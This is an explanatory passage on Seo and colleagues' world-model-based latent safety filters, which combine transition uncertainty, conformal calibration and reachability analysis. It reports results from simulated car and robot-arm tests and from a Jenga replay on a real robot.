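Seo and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network can predict what will happen next, as well as whether the current image looks familiar. Their *world model* compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that state. A *latent safety filter* applies Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to these predictions. If the policy's action would lead to a state from which failure seems unavoidable, a fallback policy takes over.

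World models can make an unfamiliar situation look familiar. In one example, the training data contained no recordings of a car entering a particular obstacle. When the model predicts a path into that obstacle, the car in the prediction jumps to a safe place instead of crashing. A check on the predicted state alone would accept this, so Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the transition, meaning the current state and the action together.

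Five or ten trained networks each predict the next latent state and estimate its random variation. The uncertainty score is the total spread of the combined predictions minus the average spread of the individual ones. If the networks all predict the same wide range, the score is low, because they model the outcome as random. If each predicts a different narrow range, the score is high, because the training data don't determine the answer.

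The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recordings set aside from training. Suppose there are 99 such recordings. For each one, the algorithm finds a score that at most 5% of its steps exceed. It then uses the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. A new recording from the same source has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold in no more than 5% of its steps.

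This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration uses none. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with the threshold 0.3 higher.

The filter treats transitions above the threshold as failures in the reachability calculation. It therefore avoids states that inevitably lead to unfamiliar ones, much as a Lyapunov density model does.

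Seo and colleagues tested several filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting states:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| No uncertainty measure | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty including random variation | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
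| Uncertainty from lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained only on successful runs treats everything else as unfamiliar, much like padding around demonstrations. Its higher failure rate suggests that examples of failures help even when the filter also measures uncertainty. Two methods that used conservative penalties without measuring uncertainty failed in 33% and 41% of runs. These methods are related to conservative barrier functions but not the same, so their failure rates don't contradict the good results reported for barrier functions.

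The team used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga action sequences that had toppled the tower. The filter with the uncertainty measure failed less often than the one without it.

Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions and doesn't rule out failures. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur. Ahmed and colleagues tested such disturbances and distractions, but their method scores each view separately and doesn't predict what an action will do.

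The car test suggests this omission matters. A filter recognised 56% of the unsafe states when it judged only how common the predicted latent state was, and one that also considered the action recognised 87%. The comparison with Ahmed and colleagues is indirect because they score images rendered from a reconstructed scene, which can't jump to a safe place the way a world model's predictions can.
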